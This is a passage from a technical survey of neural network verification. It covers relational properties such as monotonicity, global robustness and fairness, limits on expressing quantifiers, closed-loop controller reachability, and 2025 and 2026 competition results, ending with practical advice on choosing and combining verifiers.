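ReluDiff compares two networks on one input, but the same rules work for one network on two inputs, where the differences come from the inputs instead of the weights. They prove the car's monotonicity exactly, in one pass and without splits, whereas the zonotope was off by 9.75. When x rises to x′, the first neuron's sum y − 2x can only fall, so its ReLU can only fall or stay the same. The second neuron's sum 2x − y can only rise, so its ReLU can only rise or stay the same. The output is the first ReLU minus the second, so it can never rise.

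The car network is a convenient case because both neurons push the output in the same direction. ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) also never falls as x rises, but its neurons push in opposite directions. If x rises by up to 0.1, the first term rises by up to 0.2 and the second by up to 0.1, so the calculated change in output is between −0.1 and 0.2, although the true change is never negative. Like intervals on values, intervals on differences don't capture how neurons depend on one another, so the verifier has to split here too.

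### Experiments on compressed networks

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on 49 networks, comparing each with a compressed copy that stored its weights in 16 bits instead of 32. Each of the 842 problems was to prove that one output differs between the two networks by less than a set tolerance for every input in a region. For ACAS Xu, whose scores run from −0.5 to 0.5, the tolerance was 0.05. ReluVal and DeepPoly received the two networks merged into one, and each tool had 30 minutes per problem.

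| Problems | Total | ReluDiff | ReluVal | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 142 | 123 | 69 | 8 |
| Digits, every pixel can change by 3 grey levels out of 255 | 300 | 222 | 47 | 34 |
| Digits, three pixels can take any value | 300 | 300 | 297 | 280 |
| Recognising activities from phone sensors | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 842 | 745 | 413 | 322 |

ReluDiff's advantage is greatest when many inputs vary at once. ReluDiff and ReluVal both split the inputs into pieces, but on one ACAS Xu property ReluVal checked more than 66 million pieces and ReluDiff about 66,000. On the largest digit network, which has 4,096 hidden neurons, ReluDiff proved only 22 of 100 problems when every pixel could change.

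These results are strong evidence for tracking differences rather than merging networks, with two reservations. Cutting weights from 32 bits to 16 changes them very little, and small changes suit the method best. The competing tools also date from 2018 and 2019, before verifiers combined tuned linear bounds with splitting on neurons. Paulsen and colleagues expected that replacing intervals with linear bounds on the differences would improve ReluDiff further.

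A verifier can also guide the compression. *CEG4N* (Matos, Bessa and colleagues, 2022) searches for the smallest number of bits per layer that leaves the labels unchanged. A search algorithm proposes a compressed network, and ESBMC, a verifier for C programs that uses SMT solving, searches given input regions for an input that the compressed network labels differently from the original. Any such counterexample is returned to the search algorithm, and the next network it proposes must give that input its original label. The compressed networks were up to 72% more accurate than those from a leading compression technique.

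The method assumes that the original network gives a known label throughout each region, so the verifier only has to show that the compressed network gives that label too. This reduces a property of two networks to a property of one. But the method works only near inputs with known labels. The networks were also small, and the larger of the two digit networks had 35 ReLU neurons.

### Bounding several runs jointly

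Some properties compare more than two runs. An attacker may want a single pattern that makes a network misread many pictures when added to each of them, and a dirty camera lens can have a similar effect. If each picture has some pattern that fools the network, checking the pictures one at a time can't prove that no single pattern fools it on all of them.

Banerjee and Singh (2024) present RACoon, a verifier for such properties, in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*. To see how it works, suppose the same pattern, described by one number p between −1 and 1, is added to two pictures. Linear bounds show that the right label leads by at least 0.5 + p on the first picture and at least 0.5 − p on the second. Each bound can be as low as −0.5, so neither picture is provably safe on its own. But the average of the two bounds is always 0.5, so at least one is positive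 for every p, and no single pattern can fool the network on both pictures.

RACoon searches for weights that maximize the worst-case value of this kind of average, while tuning the slopes of the ReLU bounds for all the runs together. Tuning them together matters because the slopes that give the best bound for one picture alone are chosen for that picture's worst pattern, which may be harmless to the other picture.

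Banerjee and Singh checked this on four networks, using a pair of pictures for each. The verifier ruled out a common pattern on all four when it tuned the slopes jointly, but on none when it tuned them separately, even when it then combined the finished bounds in a linear program.

They then compared RACoon with the best earlier verifier for these properties, which records that the runs share a pattern but calculates the bounds for each run separately. The task was to prove how many pictures in a batch the network must still classify correctly, whatever the pattern. Each batch had 20 handwritten digits or 10 small photographs, and results were averaged over ten batches. RACoon raised the guaranteed accuracy by up to 16.5% for digits and 22% for photographs. In a related test on strings of 20 binary digits, it lowered the largest possible number of misread digits by up to 8. It was slower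 than the earlier verifier, but took less than 8 seconds for a batch of digits on one of the larger networks.

An exact encoding needs a choice between two cases for every ReLU in every run. RACoon makes such choices only for the outputs, and a digit classifier has ten outputs but may have thousands of ReLUs. However, RACoon is incomplete. Banerjee and Singh suggest using it to calculate the bounds inside branch and bound, which they leave for later work. Existing complete verifiers are also incomplete for properties of several runs, as Banerjee and Singh say, if they handle each run in isolation. Placing copies of the network side by side makes these verifiers complete again but gives them more neurons to split.

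### Experiments on global robustness and fairness

For global robustness, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen ask how confident a network must be before a given change to a picture can never alter its label. Their tool, VHAGaR, searches for the highest confidence at which the change can still alter the label. It encodes two copies of the network as a mixed-integer program, a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 0 or 1 depending on whether its input is positive. If the search runs out of time, VHAGaR still returns a lower and an upper bound on that confidence.

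To make the search manageable, VHAGaR uses a fast gradient method to look for confidently classified inputs that the change flips, which gives the solver a good starting point. It also adds constraints between matching neurons in the two copies. For example, suppose the change blackens one pixel, and the network has four neurons in its first layer and two in its second. If three of the first-layer neurons don't take that pixel as input, they must have the same values in both copies, so the solver has nine choices to make instead of twelve.

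Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested VHAGaR on image classifiers with a limit of three hours per problem, and compared it with Marabou:

- The average gap between the lower and upper bounds was 1.9 for VHAGaR and 154.7 for Marabou.
- VHAGaR was 130.6 times faster than Marabou.
- It was 78.6 times faster than a version of itself without the two additions.

In one test, the verifiers had to find how confident the network must be in a "2" to guarantee that a black square of 3 × 3 pixels over the centre of the picture can't change the classification to "3". VHAGaR found the exact answer. The version without the additions left a gap of 10.1, and Marabou left a gap of 86.6.

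The comparison with Marabou doesn't isolate the effect of linking the copies, because Marabou answers yes-or-no queries and needs a series of them to find the smallest threshold, whereas VHAGaR solves one optimisation problem. The comparison with a reduced version of VHAGaR is better evidence that the links between copies and the initial search help.

VHAGaR's guarantee covers every possible picture, including meaningless noise. The confidence it requires may therefore be higher than realistic pictures need.

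Athavale and colleagues use the same formula for fairness and global robustness, changing only the condition that selects which pairs of inputs to compare. They extended Marabou with the two-copy construction and their approximation of softmax, and used binary search to find the lowest confidence at which the property holds. The method produced both proofs and counterexamples on four networks trained on public datasets.

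Earlier fairness verifiers grouped people by attributes with a fixed set of values and compared only people in the same group. Athavale and colleagues object that this method counts every change of label along a continuous input, such as income, as a violation, even where the network is unsure. Their confidence threshold removes these cases, but it also removes any protection for people near the decision boundary, who may be most affected by a small bias.

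### Monotonicity in the competition

The NN4Sys benchmark in the 2025 competition combines monotonicity with ordinary limits on the output. Its twelve networks do jobs inside computer systems. Two predict where a record sits in a database, four estimate how many rows a database query will return, and six choose the quality of a video stream. The specifications limit the prediction error of all twelve and also require the last two kinds of network to be monotonic. The networks have up to 37 million parameters and between 1 and 308 inputs. All the properties that the tools settled were true:

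| Tool | Proved, out of 194 |
|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 194 |
| NeuralSAT | 120 |
| SobolBox | none (107 reported) |
| PyRAT | 40 |
| nnenum | 22 |
| NNV | 17 |

Excluding SobolBox, which only samples, the tools' results differ much more on this benchmark than on LinearizeNN, where most tools proved every true property. But Kaulen and colleagues do not report results for monotonicity separately, so the difficulty could also come from the size and structure of the networks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the benchmark, which may have given its tool an advantage.

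Monotonicity is much easier to verify if one of the two inputs is fixed. Another 2025 benchmark, from Collins Aerospace, concerns networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft parts. Some of its properties require monotonicity only around a given set of sensor readings. The network's output for those readings is known, so the property can be written as a limit on the output of a single run. Six tools solved all 62 instances of this benchmark, which also includes robustness and simple range properties.

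The two ACAS Xu benchmarks in the 2026 extended track are a more direct test because both compare runs. CORA used zonotopes to score on both, so region-based tools can now handle at least some properties of this kind.

### Telling the solver that networks match

Merging two copies of a network into one larger network before verification leaves no record that the halves are related. Roy and colleagues object that this prevents the verifier from sharing bounds between the copies. A VNN-LIB 2.0 query can instead declare that the two networks are equal or isomorphic.

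If the two networks are identical and their inputs come from the same region, any bounds on the neurons of one copy also hold for the other, so the verifier has to calculate them only once. Similarly, if a solver with clause learning rules out a combination of neuron signs in one copy based on the network and the input region alone, it can rule out the same combination in the other copy without searching.

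Isomorphic networks share a structure but not their weights, so a bound for one may be wrong for the other. The shared structure lets a verifier pair their neurons, which ReluDiff needs to do to track differences between the networks. Neurons can also be paired across two copies of the same network, which helps with verifying monotonicity and global robustness.

Roy and colleagues expect sharing to improve efficiency drastically, but they don't measure the improvement. VHAGaR uses links of the same kind, and its results suggest that they are right about closely related runs. For runs on very different inputs, matching neurons may have little in common, and the gain could be small.

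The new format lets two isomorphic networks use different number types, such as 32-bit and 16-bit floating-point numbers, but does not let an inequality mix types. A user therefore cannot state a bound on the difference between the outputs of a network and its compressed version when their types differ. Declaring everything as real numbers makes the bound expressible, but the proof then covers the change in the weights and not the extra rounding when the compressed network runs.

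## Requirements that one query cannot express

A query tests only whether some assignment of numbers satisfies a list of constraints. This is enough for any "for every input" property, including one that compares two inputs, but other requirements don't fit. They may mix "for every" with "there is", refer to what a picture shows, leave out unlikely inputs, or concern behaviour over time.

### "There is" and "for every … there is"

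Suppose we want to show that some pair of readings makes the car network output at least 9. This requirement is already a query, so we don't negate it. If the query is satisfiable, the requirement is true and the solution is a witness. Here, x = −3.25 and y = 3 give an output of 9.5.

Region-based analysis can't by itself confirm a requirement that some output be possible, because its output region may contain values that the network never produces. For g(x, y) = |y − 2x|, interval analysis gave a range of 0 to 19.5. The value 15 is in that range, but g never exceeds 9.75. The region can only rule values out, so to confirm that an output is possible, the verifier has to find an input and run it through the network to check that it produces that output.

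A requirement can also mix the two, as in "for every x between −1 and 1, there is a y with f(x, y) = 0". This requirement is true because y = 2x always works. Its negation is that for some x, every y gives a nonzero output. The negation still contains "every", so constraints on one x and one y can't express it. If we ask for any x and y with f(x, y) ≠ 0, the solver may return x = 0 and y = 1, which is not a counterexample because y = 0 works for that x.

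Vehicle has the same limitation. It turns each "exists" into a query and each "forall" into a negated query, but it can't translate one nested inside the other. Daggitt and colleagues call this restriction unavoidable with current solvers. *Quantifiers*, in the Vehicle manual, gives surjectivity as an example of a property that users can't write: for every value y, there is an input x with f(x) = y. Moving the "exists" into a separate function doesn't help. A specification can still contain both quantifiers in separate properties, and Vehicle then returns counterexamples for the "forall" properties and witnesses for the "exists" ones.

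There are three ways round the restriction in some cases:

- **Finite choices.** The restriction applies only to infinite sets. If a controller has five possible actions, "there is a safe action" means "action 1 is safe, or action 2 is safe, …", which is an ordinary property.
- **A rule for choosing.** If the user knows that y = 2x works, the requirement becomes "for every x, f(x, 2x) = 0".
- **Continuity.** For x between −1 and 1, f(x, −3) is always negative and f(x, 3) is always positive. The output changes continuously with y, so it must be 0 somewhere in between. Two ordinary queries prove this without finding the y.

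### The cost of alternation

A general algorithm exists for ReLU networks. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) defines a logic that combines networks, linear inequalities and any arrangement of quantifiers, and proves that it is decidable. The algorithm writes real numbers as infinite strings of binary digits and builds an automaton, a simple machine that reads strings, to accept exactly those that satisfy the formula. Each "for every" requires swapping the accepted and rejected strings, which can make the automaton exponentially larger. The proof does not provide a practical tool.

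*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows how the difficulty of deciding a property depends on its quantifiers. The polynomial hierarchy arranges problems in levels of complexity. Ordinary verification queries are on the first level, and a ReLU network property with k alternating blocks of quantifiers is at level k or lower.

One of Wurm's examples is a backdoor, where an attacker tampers with the training data so that the network gives a chosen label to every picture containing a certain small patch. Detecting it means deciding whether some patch makes the network give that label to every picture containing the patch. Wurm proves that this problem is among the hardest on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy when each pixel of the patch takes values from a finite list. A polynomial number of ordinary queries therefore can't settle every case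 unless the hierarchy collapses, which most computer scientists doubt.

We can still try every patch if there are few. A black-and-white patch of 3 × 3 pixels has 512 possible patterns, so it needs at most 512 ordinary queries, but a 5 × 5 patch has over 33 million patterns. Practical scanners such as Neural Cleanse instead search for promising patches and test each one. Many treat pixel values as continuous so that they can follow gradients, but this can change the answer. Wurm constructs a network for which a grey pixel acts as a trigger although neither a black nor a white one does. This may help explain why scanners sometimes report triggers that nobody planted.

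Some "for every … there is" properties are easier than the general case. A network with one output is surjective, meaning it reaches every number, exactly when its output has neither an upper nor a lower limit, so surjectivity can be stated without "for every". For two-layer networks with one output, *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that surjectivity is equivalent to an NP-complete problem, which puts it on the first level of the polynomial hierarchy. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), surjectivity is solvable in polynomial time for networks with one input but is NP-hard for networks with two.

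### What a picture shows

A self-driving car should brake if its camera shows a stop sign. Both approaches can handle "if … then", but nobody knows how to write "shows a stop sign" as constraints on pixels. Bollig remarks, about recognising dogs and cats, that anyone who could write such a definition probably wouldn't need a neural network.

Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, use a second network in place of the definition. They train this specification network, g, to detect stop signs. If f is the network that drives the car, the requirement becomes:

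if g(x) = yes, then f(x) = decelerate.

This is an ordinary property of two networks that receive the same picture. The 2022 paper introduced NeSAL, a language for such properties. Marabou accepted only one network per query at the time, so the researchers modified it. VNN-LIB 2.0 can now express the same property directly. Cordeiro and colleagues wrote in 2025 that NeSAL has no implementation, but the 2022 paper describes a working prototype and links to its code.

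A proof of this kind shows only that the two networks agree in the way the property requires. If g misses signs that are partly covered in snow, f can ignore them too without violating the property. If g mistakes a red balloon for a stop sign, the verifier may report a counterexample in which f was right to keep driving. Xie and colleagues recommend training g on different data from f, preferably with a different architecture, so that the two are less likely to share mistakes. They also suggest that regulators could supply specification networks. In either case, someone still has to test g on real pictures to find out how often it is right.

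In one experiment, Xie and colleagues used small networks to classify German traffic signs in pictures shrunk to 16 × 16 pixels. For every network they tried, the prototype proved that whenever g detects a certain sign, f gives the same answer. They believe this happened because g never detected the sign at such low resolution. If so, the proof is worthless, because the property would hold for any classifier f. A user can check for this with one existential query that searches for a picture that makes g answer "yes".

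### Likely inputs

A property that covers every possible picture also covers random noise. When Xie and colleagues asked whether a digit classifier was always confident in its answers, none of the counterexamples looked like a digit. An engineer would rather verify the network only on the pictures it will receive in use, but Cordeiro and colleagues point out that these usually have no precise definition. The most common substitute is a small region around each training example.

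Xie and colleagues tried an autoencoder, a network that is trained to reproduce its input and does so badly when the input is unlike its training data. They limited the property to pictures that the autoencoder reproduced closely, and the counterexamples then resembled digits. But how closely the autoencoder reproduces a picture doesn't measure how probable that picture is.

VeriFlow, the system by Abu Zaid and colleagues that turns random numbers into pictures, can restrict the inputs to a set with a chosen probability. It works in three steps:

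1. It draws random numbers z₁, z₂, … from a distribution in which the probability density falls as |z₁| + |z₂| + … grows. The most likely numbers are therefore those for which this sum is at most some limit r.
2. It calculates the r that gives the chosen probability. For a single number with the standard Laplace distribution, the probability is 1 − e⁻ʳ, so r = 4.6 covers about 99%.
3. A network called a flow turns these numbers into pictures. The flow is reversible and stretches volume by the same factor everywhere, so the most likely 99% of the numbers become the most likely 99% of the pictures.

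The limit on the sum is a set of linear inequalities, so both SMT solvers and region-based tools can use it. Abu Zaid and colleagues tested Marabou and ERAN, a region-based tool, on 10 × 10 pixel images. Both took only seconds on classifiers with up to 15 layers. When the input region grew, Marabou timed out after 200 seconds on a problem that ERAN proved in 20 milliseconds.

The guarantee is weaker than an ordinary proof in two ways. It doesn't cover inputs outside the chosen set, which is a serious gap if an attacker can pick unusual ones. The probability also comes from the flow, so "99% of pictures" means 99% of those the flow generates. If the flow has learned the wrong distribution, or conditions change after training, the guarantee could cover a very different share of real pictures.

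The published tests also used a much smaller set, the most typical 1% of the flow's own pictures, so a proof for that set leaves the other 99% unchecked. The speed tests covered only part of this set, because the whole set isn't a zonotope.

A user may instead want to prove that at least 90% of the inputs in a region satisfy a condition. An output region can't establish this, because it doesn't show how many inputs lead to each output. *PREMAP* (2024) starts from the output condition, computes a set of inputs that all satisfy it, and measures what fraction of the input region the set fills. The set may leave out some inputs that satisfy the condition, so the measured fraction is a lower bound.

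We can do the same by hand for the car network, to bound the share of readings for which the output is at least 0. If we divide the readings into a 4 × 4 grid, the output is at least 0 throughout six of the 16 boxes, so the share is at least 37.5%. The true share is 50%, and a finer grid would give a bound closer to it.

### A controller in a loop

A controller's output changes the state of the physical system, and the new state becomes the controller's next input. For the car on the road, one property of the network was enough to prove safety for any length of time, because the proof identified a set of states that the car never leaves. If nobody can find such a set, we can start from a region of states and calculate where the system could be after each step.

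VNN-LIB has no way to describe motion over time. If the equations of motion are linear in each step, a user can write one query with a copy of the controller for every step, but the number of neurons grows with the number of steps. Most physical systems also move continuously and have nonlinear equations of motion.

Feeding the bounds from one step into the next seems simple, but the errors build up quickly. Take the car with no wind and an exact sensor, and suppose that its current position p and previous position q both start between −1 and 1. With the two-neuron controller, the next position, 2p − q + f(p, q), is always 0. Interval analysis bounds f and 2p − q separately, each between −3 and 3, so it gives −6 to 6 for the next position. Repeating the calculation gives:

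| Step | True position | Boxes | Zonotopes (DeepZ rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −6 to 6 | −1.5 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 0 | −26 to 26 | −2 to 2 |
| 3 | 0 | −116 to 116 | −2.75 to 2.75 |

The boxes grow because they don't capture the fact that the controller steers left when the car is on the right. They combine the worst position with the worst steering, and the next step is computed from that impossible combination. The zonotope preserves the relation between position and steering, so only the ReLU errors accumulate, and they do so far more slowly.

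A tool for closed loops therefore has to keep the controller's output as a function of the state while it calculates the motion.

### The 2026 competition for closed loops

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 benchmarks, including cruise control, pendulums, a quadrotor and a spacecraft. The tools keep the link between state and action in different ways:

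- **CORA** uses polynomial zonotopes, whose noise terms can be multiplied together, so the regions can have curved sides.
- **CROWN-Reach** combines linear bounds on the network with a Taylor model of the physical system, which is a polynomial plus an interval for the error.
- **JuliaReach** also uses Taylor models for the physical system, but zonotopes for the network.
- **immrax** combines linear bounds on the network with intervals or flat-sided regions.

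Most benchmarks require the system to avoid danger, or to reach a target, within a fixed time of 0.4 to 40 seconds. Several benchmarks have more than one version, and the tools attempted different selections, so the totals below are not a ranking:

| Tool | Verified | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 14 | 7 | 2 |
| CROWN-Reach | 14 | 7 | 1 |
| JuliaReach | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| immrax | 4 | 2 | 0 |

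Some of these results are for a different or narrower problem than the benchmark specifies. immrax assumes that the controller reacts continuously, whereas the benchmark controllers update their output at fixed intervals. Because of this difference, it disproved the single-pendulum requirement that the other three tools verified. In the aircraft benchmark, the pilot may choose among several accelerations and the requirement covers every choice, but the tools checked only fixed strategies, such as always choosing the middle value.

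No tool solved the spacecraft benchmark, which limits the craft's speed according to its distance from the docking target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to this nonlinear requirement. It may not be the only obstacle, because CORA's developers also report that their calculated region "explodes over time". JuliaReach could prove the requirement once the range of starting speeds was halved.

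CartPole shows the effect of many steps. Its controller balances a pole on a moving cart, acting every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 steps. CORA verified it only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width, and the table lists this as a success.

Splitting the starting region helps but can be slow. CROWN-Reach cut the quadrotor's starting region into 1,024 pieces and needed almost an hour, while CORA verified the same benchmark in 33 seconds. JuliaReach succeeded only with starting ranges a hundredth as wide.

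All the controllers are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and five hidden layers. The set of solved problems has hardly changed since 2025. Changing the controller can help more than changing the tool. The navigation benchmark has two controllers for the same robot, one with standard training and one trained on whole sets of states to make it more robust. CORA verified the standard controller in 412 seconds and the robust one in about 2 seconds. JuliaReach could verify only the robust one.

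## Choosing a method and checking its answer

The leading verifiers combine region-based analysis with SMT solving, so a user rarely has to choose between them. In practice, the user decides how to write the property, what to split on, and how far to trust the verdict.

### The 2026 competition

The regular track of the July 2026 competition had 3,373 problems in 24 benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues gave the best tool on each benchmark 100 points and scaled the other tools' scores to match, so the highest possible total was 2,400. Tools received penalties for wrong verdicts or missing counterexamples.

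| Verifier | Main technique | Score | Solved | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | Several, with branch and bound | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | SMT-style search with abstraction | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | Star sets | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | Zonotopes, branch and bound | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
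| Bright | Linear bounds, branch and bound | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | Star sets and zonotopes | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | Linear bounds without splitting | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | Abstraction, branch and bound | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| nnenum | Star sets | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | Sampling | 450.8 | 559, of which 204 are not proofs | 2 |
| Agate | Intervals, input splitting | 0 | 254 | 955 |

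Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools use graphics processors to calculate linear bounds and combine these with branch and bound. Kaulen and colleagues had reached the same conclusion in 2025, when α,β-CROWN came first, NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third.

The order of the lower-ranked tools depends partly on penalties and how many benchmarks each tool entered. NeuralSAT received 86 of its 94 penalties on one benchmark of sentence classifiers. Without those penalties, its 963 correct answers there would have earned about 89 points, just enough to overtake PyRAT.

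Vibecheck was new in 2026. Two people at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming assistant. It uses zonotopes, star sets, tuned linear bounds, mixed-integer programming, and branch and bound. It received no penalties.

The developers could choose their tools' settings for each benchmark, so an ordinary user should expect somewhat worse results. NeuralSAT's developers say it needs no tuning. Licences may also matter, because NNV and CORA need MATLAB, and PyRAT is closed source, with a free licence for academic research.

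### How the approaches merged

NeuralSAT organises its search the way general-purpose SMT solvers such as Z3 do. One part of the program treats whether each neuron is above or below zero as a true-or-false choice, and uses clause learning to record combinations it has ruled out. Another part checks whether the choices made so far still allow a counterexample. NeuralSAT does this check with region-based bounds, where Z3 would use an arithmetic solver.

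Other tools combine the two approaches. Marabou, an SMT-based verifier, computes DeepPoly bounds during its search. α,β-CROWN passes some smaller networks to a mixed-integer solver. It also tightens its bounds with constraints inferred during branch and bound, a technique that resembles clause learning.

Results on the ACAS Xu benchmark show how much faster verifiers have become since *Reluplex*. The benchmark tests four properties on all 45 networks and six more on one network each, for a total of 186 instances. The original SMT runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, each instance had a limit of 116 seconds, and α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Faster hardware explains part of the improvement, but solving every instance doesn't require a graphics processor. In 2025, nnenum solved all 186 on ordinary processors,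 while NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN did so with graphics processors.

The SAT ReLU benchmark is closer to the problems that SMT solvers traditionally handle well. Edoardo Manino generated 100 random logic puzzles, half of them solvable, and turned each into a network with one hidden layer. For each network, the verifier must find an input that solves the puzzle and uses only the values 0 and 1, which are checked by two separate output conditions, or prove that no such input exists. In 2025, NeuralSAT, CORA and α,β-CROWN decided all 100 cases. PyRAT decided 59, finding an input for all 50 solvable puzzles but proving only 9 of the other 50 unsolvable. In 2026, PyRAT decided 89, while Vibecheck, NeuralSAT, Bright and α,β-CROWN decided all 100.

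NeuralSAT's SMT-style search had no measurable advantage over branch and bound with good linear bounds, even on logic puzzles. But the puzzles have at most 100 variables, and an advantage might appear on larger ones.

### A procedure for choosing

The order below puts cheap steps first, so that the expensive search runs only on properties that need it.

| Step | What to do | How it affects the choice |
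|---|---|---|
| 1. Classify the property | See which variables share an inequality, and look for curves, several runs or "there is" | Most tools can handle separate bounds and linear relations. Curves and several runs leave fewer tools. A mix of "for every" and "there is" needs rewriting first. |
| 2. Check the input format | Find out whether the tool accepts the property as written | If it doesn't, add an output to the network or divide the property into several queries. |
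| 3. Look at the network | Count its inputs and unstable neurons, and list its activation functions | With few inputs, split the inputs. With many, split on neurons. For curved functions, use a tool that can bound and split them. |
| 4. Search for a counterexample | Run a gradient search | If it finds one, the property is false and no proof is possible. |
| 5. Make one region-based pass | Calculate linear bounds or a zonotope | If the bounds are tight enough, the property is proved. |
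| 6. Run a complete search | Use branch and bound, or an SMT solver | Branch and bound is the usual choice. An SMT solver suits unusual constraints and checkable proofs. |
| 7. Check the answer | Replay a counterexample, or check a proof | The amount of checking depends on what a wrong answer would cost. |

SuperSimple only searches for counterexamples and computes bounds, so its results are good evidence for trying those two steps first. Its search method, projected gradient descent, starts from an allowed input and repeatedly moves it in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation, while keeping it within the allowed region. The search found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN. The bounds then proved 544 properties, 27% as many as α,β-CROWN.

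The second percentage would probably be higher in ordinary use, because several benchmarks make the competition harder by leaving out properties that a basic bound calculation can prove. On malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 properties and α,β-CROWN proved 121.

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen's Relusplitter takes a network and produces another that computes the same function but has more unstable neurons, which makes the same property harder to verify. A fast region-based pass is useful even if it fails to prove the property, because it counts the unstable neurons.

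Agate, which combined plain intervals with input splitting, proved 85 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties. Those networks have five inputs, and the properties don't relate inputs to outputs. Agate proved none of the 59 true LinearizeNN properties, which do relate inputs to outputs, although eight tools with sound methods proved them all. This fits the calculation for the car, where intervals lost the link between the output and the inputs. But Agate was unfinished, so a problem with reading or running the LinearizeNN networks could also be the cause.

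### Four specifications

| Specification | How to write it | Start with | If the result is inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness of an image classifier | One box of inputs and one way to fail for each wrong label | Gradient search, then linear bounds | Branch and bound on neurons, with a graphics processor |
| The car stays on the road | The relation itself in VNN-LIB 2.0, or an added output | Zonotopes or tuned linear bounds | Split the two inputs or the neurons, or use Marabou |
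| The car steers back harder as it drifts further | Two declarations of the same network, with a small margin on the outputs | Gradient search, then bounds on the difference between the runs | Branch and bound on the two copies together |
| The car returns to the centre line | Products in VNN-LIB 2.0, or V built into the network, leaving out a region around the target | Linear bounds that cover squares and products | Split inputs and neurons, or use dReal if there are few variables |

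**Image robustness.** Almost every verifier accepts robustness properties, so the choice depends on speed. Images have too many pixels for a verifier to split on the inputs. On TinyImageNet, a benchmark of 200 photographs and a network with 3.6 million parameters, Vibecheck solved 178 instances, α,β-CROWN 177, PyRAT 110 and NNV 90. α,β-CROWN also proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters, although some of those properties let only a few pixels change.

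Even the best verifiers sometimes time out. Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers with a method designed to make robustness provable, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 pictures for each. It timed out after 1,000 seconds on 5% of the 60,000 properties, ranging from about 1% for the best network to 14% for the worst. A user who can retrain the network may therefore gain more from retraining than from a longer time limit.

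The car's road property involves only two inputs, so several methods are practical. The main mistake would be to use plain intervals. Marabou proved the property in 2022, and the LinearizeNN results suggest that most current region-based tools could too, so a user can choose by convenience. A tool that accepts the relation directly avoids the risk of a sign error in an added output.

**Monotonicity.** The search for a counterexample deserves more time here, because training does not normally make a network monotonic. For example, all 50 properties in the ACAS Xu monotonicity benchmark were false. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT and NNV found all the counterexamples, and CORA found 47. Since none of the properties was true, the benchmark does not show which tools can prove monotonicity.

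The companion benchmark, which compares ACAS Xu networks of the same structure, does test whether verifiers can prove properties. α,β-CROWN proved 46 properties and found counterexamples to the other four. PyRAT proved 40, Vibecheck 34 and CORA 28. General-purpose verifiers can therefore prove many properties that compare two small networks, even without a method designed to track the differences between them. Bounds on those differences are likely to matter more for larger networks.

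The choice of tool matters most for the Lyapunov condition. In the LSNC-ReLU benchmark, which concerns a drone's stability, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved all 68 true properties in 2026. PyRAT found eight of the 12 counterexamples and NNV found nine, but neither proved any of the true properties, even though the network has only 275 parameters and no curved functions. If the condition contains curved functions, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT are reasonable starting points, since each solved at least 49 of the 50 nonlinear cruise-control problems.

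dReal is an alternative for a system with a few state variables and functions such as sines, which VNN-LIB cannot express.

### Where an SMT solver is still the better choice

There is no recent evidence that SMT solvers are faster than other verifiers, so the reasons to choose one now are the queries it accepts and the results it returns. Marabou entered neither the 2025 nor the 2026 competition, so nobody has compared it with current tools under the same conditions. The evidence on general-purpose SMT solvers is unfavourable; CVC5, for example, failed on ACAS Xu.

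Marabou accepts arbitrary linear constraints, so it is a good choice for requirements that other tools don't support, particularly those about hidden neurons. VNN-LIB 2.0 can also express such requirements, but users have to check that their verifier supports that part of the format.

An SMT solver is also worth considering when someone else must be able to check the proof. Marabou and PICID can write checkable proofs, though doing so makes them somewhat slower. This advantage may not last, since NeuralSAT's developers have also published work on proofs. The competition's organisers want to eventually require a checkable proof for every "unsatisfiable" verdict.

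For everything else, the competition results favour branch and bound with linear bounds.

### Running more than one verifier

If one verifier fails on a problem, another may solve it. In the 2022 competition, nnenum and PeregriNN both did well on fully connected networks, but each solved many problems that the other could not. Running several verifiers in parallel and stopping when one finishes can therefore solve more problems than running any one of them alone.

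The possible gain from adding other tools has shrunk as α,β-CROWN has improved. In 2026, α,β-CROWN left only 209 of the 3,373 problems unsolved, so adding all the other tools could have raised the number solved by less than 7%. The gain could be larger for users who lack its developers' experience in choosing settings.

A second verifier also serves as a check on the first, and the check is strongest if the two have little in common. PyRAT and α,β-CROWN, for example, come from different teams and use different abstract domains. SuperSimple would be a weaker check on α,β-CROWN because it calculates its bounds with a library that the α,β-CROWN team wrote, and a bug in that library could affect both.

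### What to do with "unknown"

The competition treats an inconclusive result, a timeout and a crash alike, but each needs a different response. More time helps only if the tool was still splitting. If it stopped because its bounds were too loose and it has no way to split, the user needs a tighter method. If the tool doesn't support an operation in the network, the user has to change the network or the tool.

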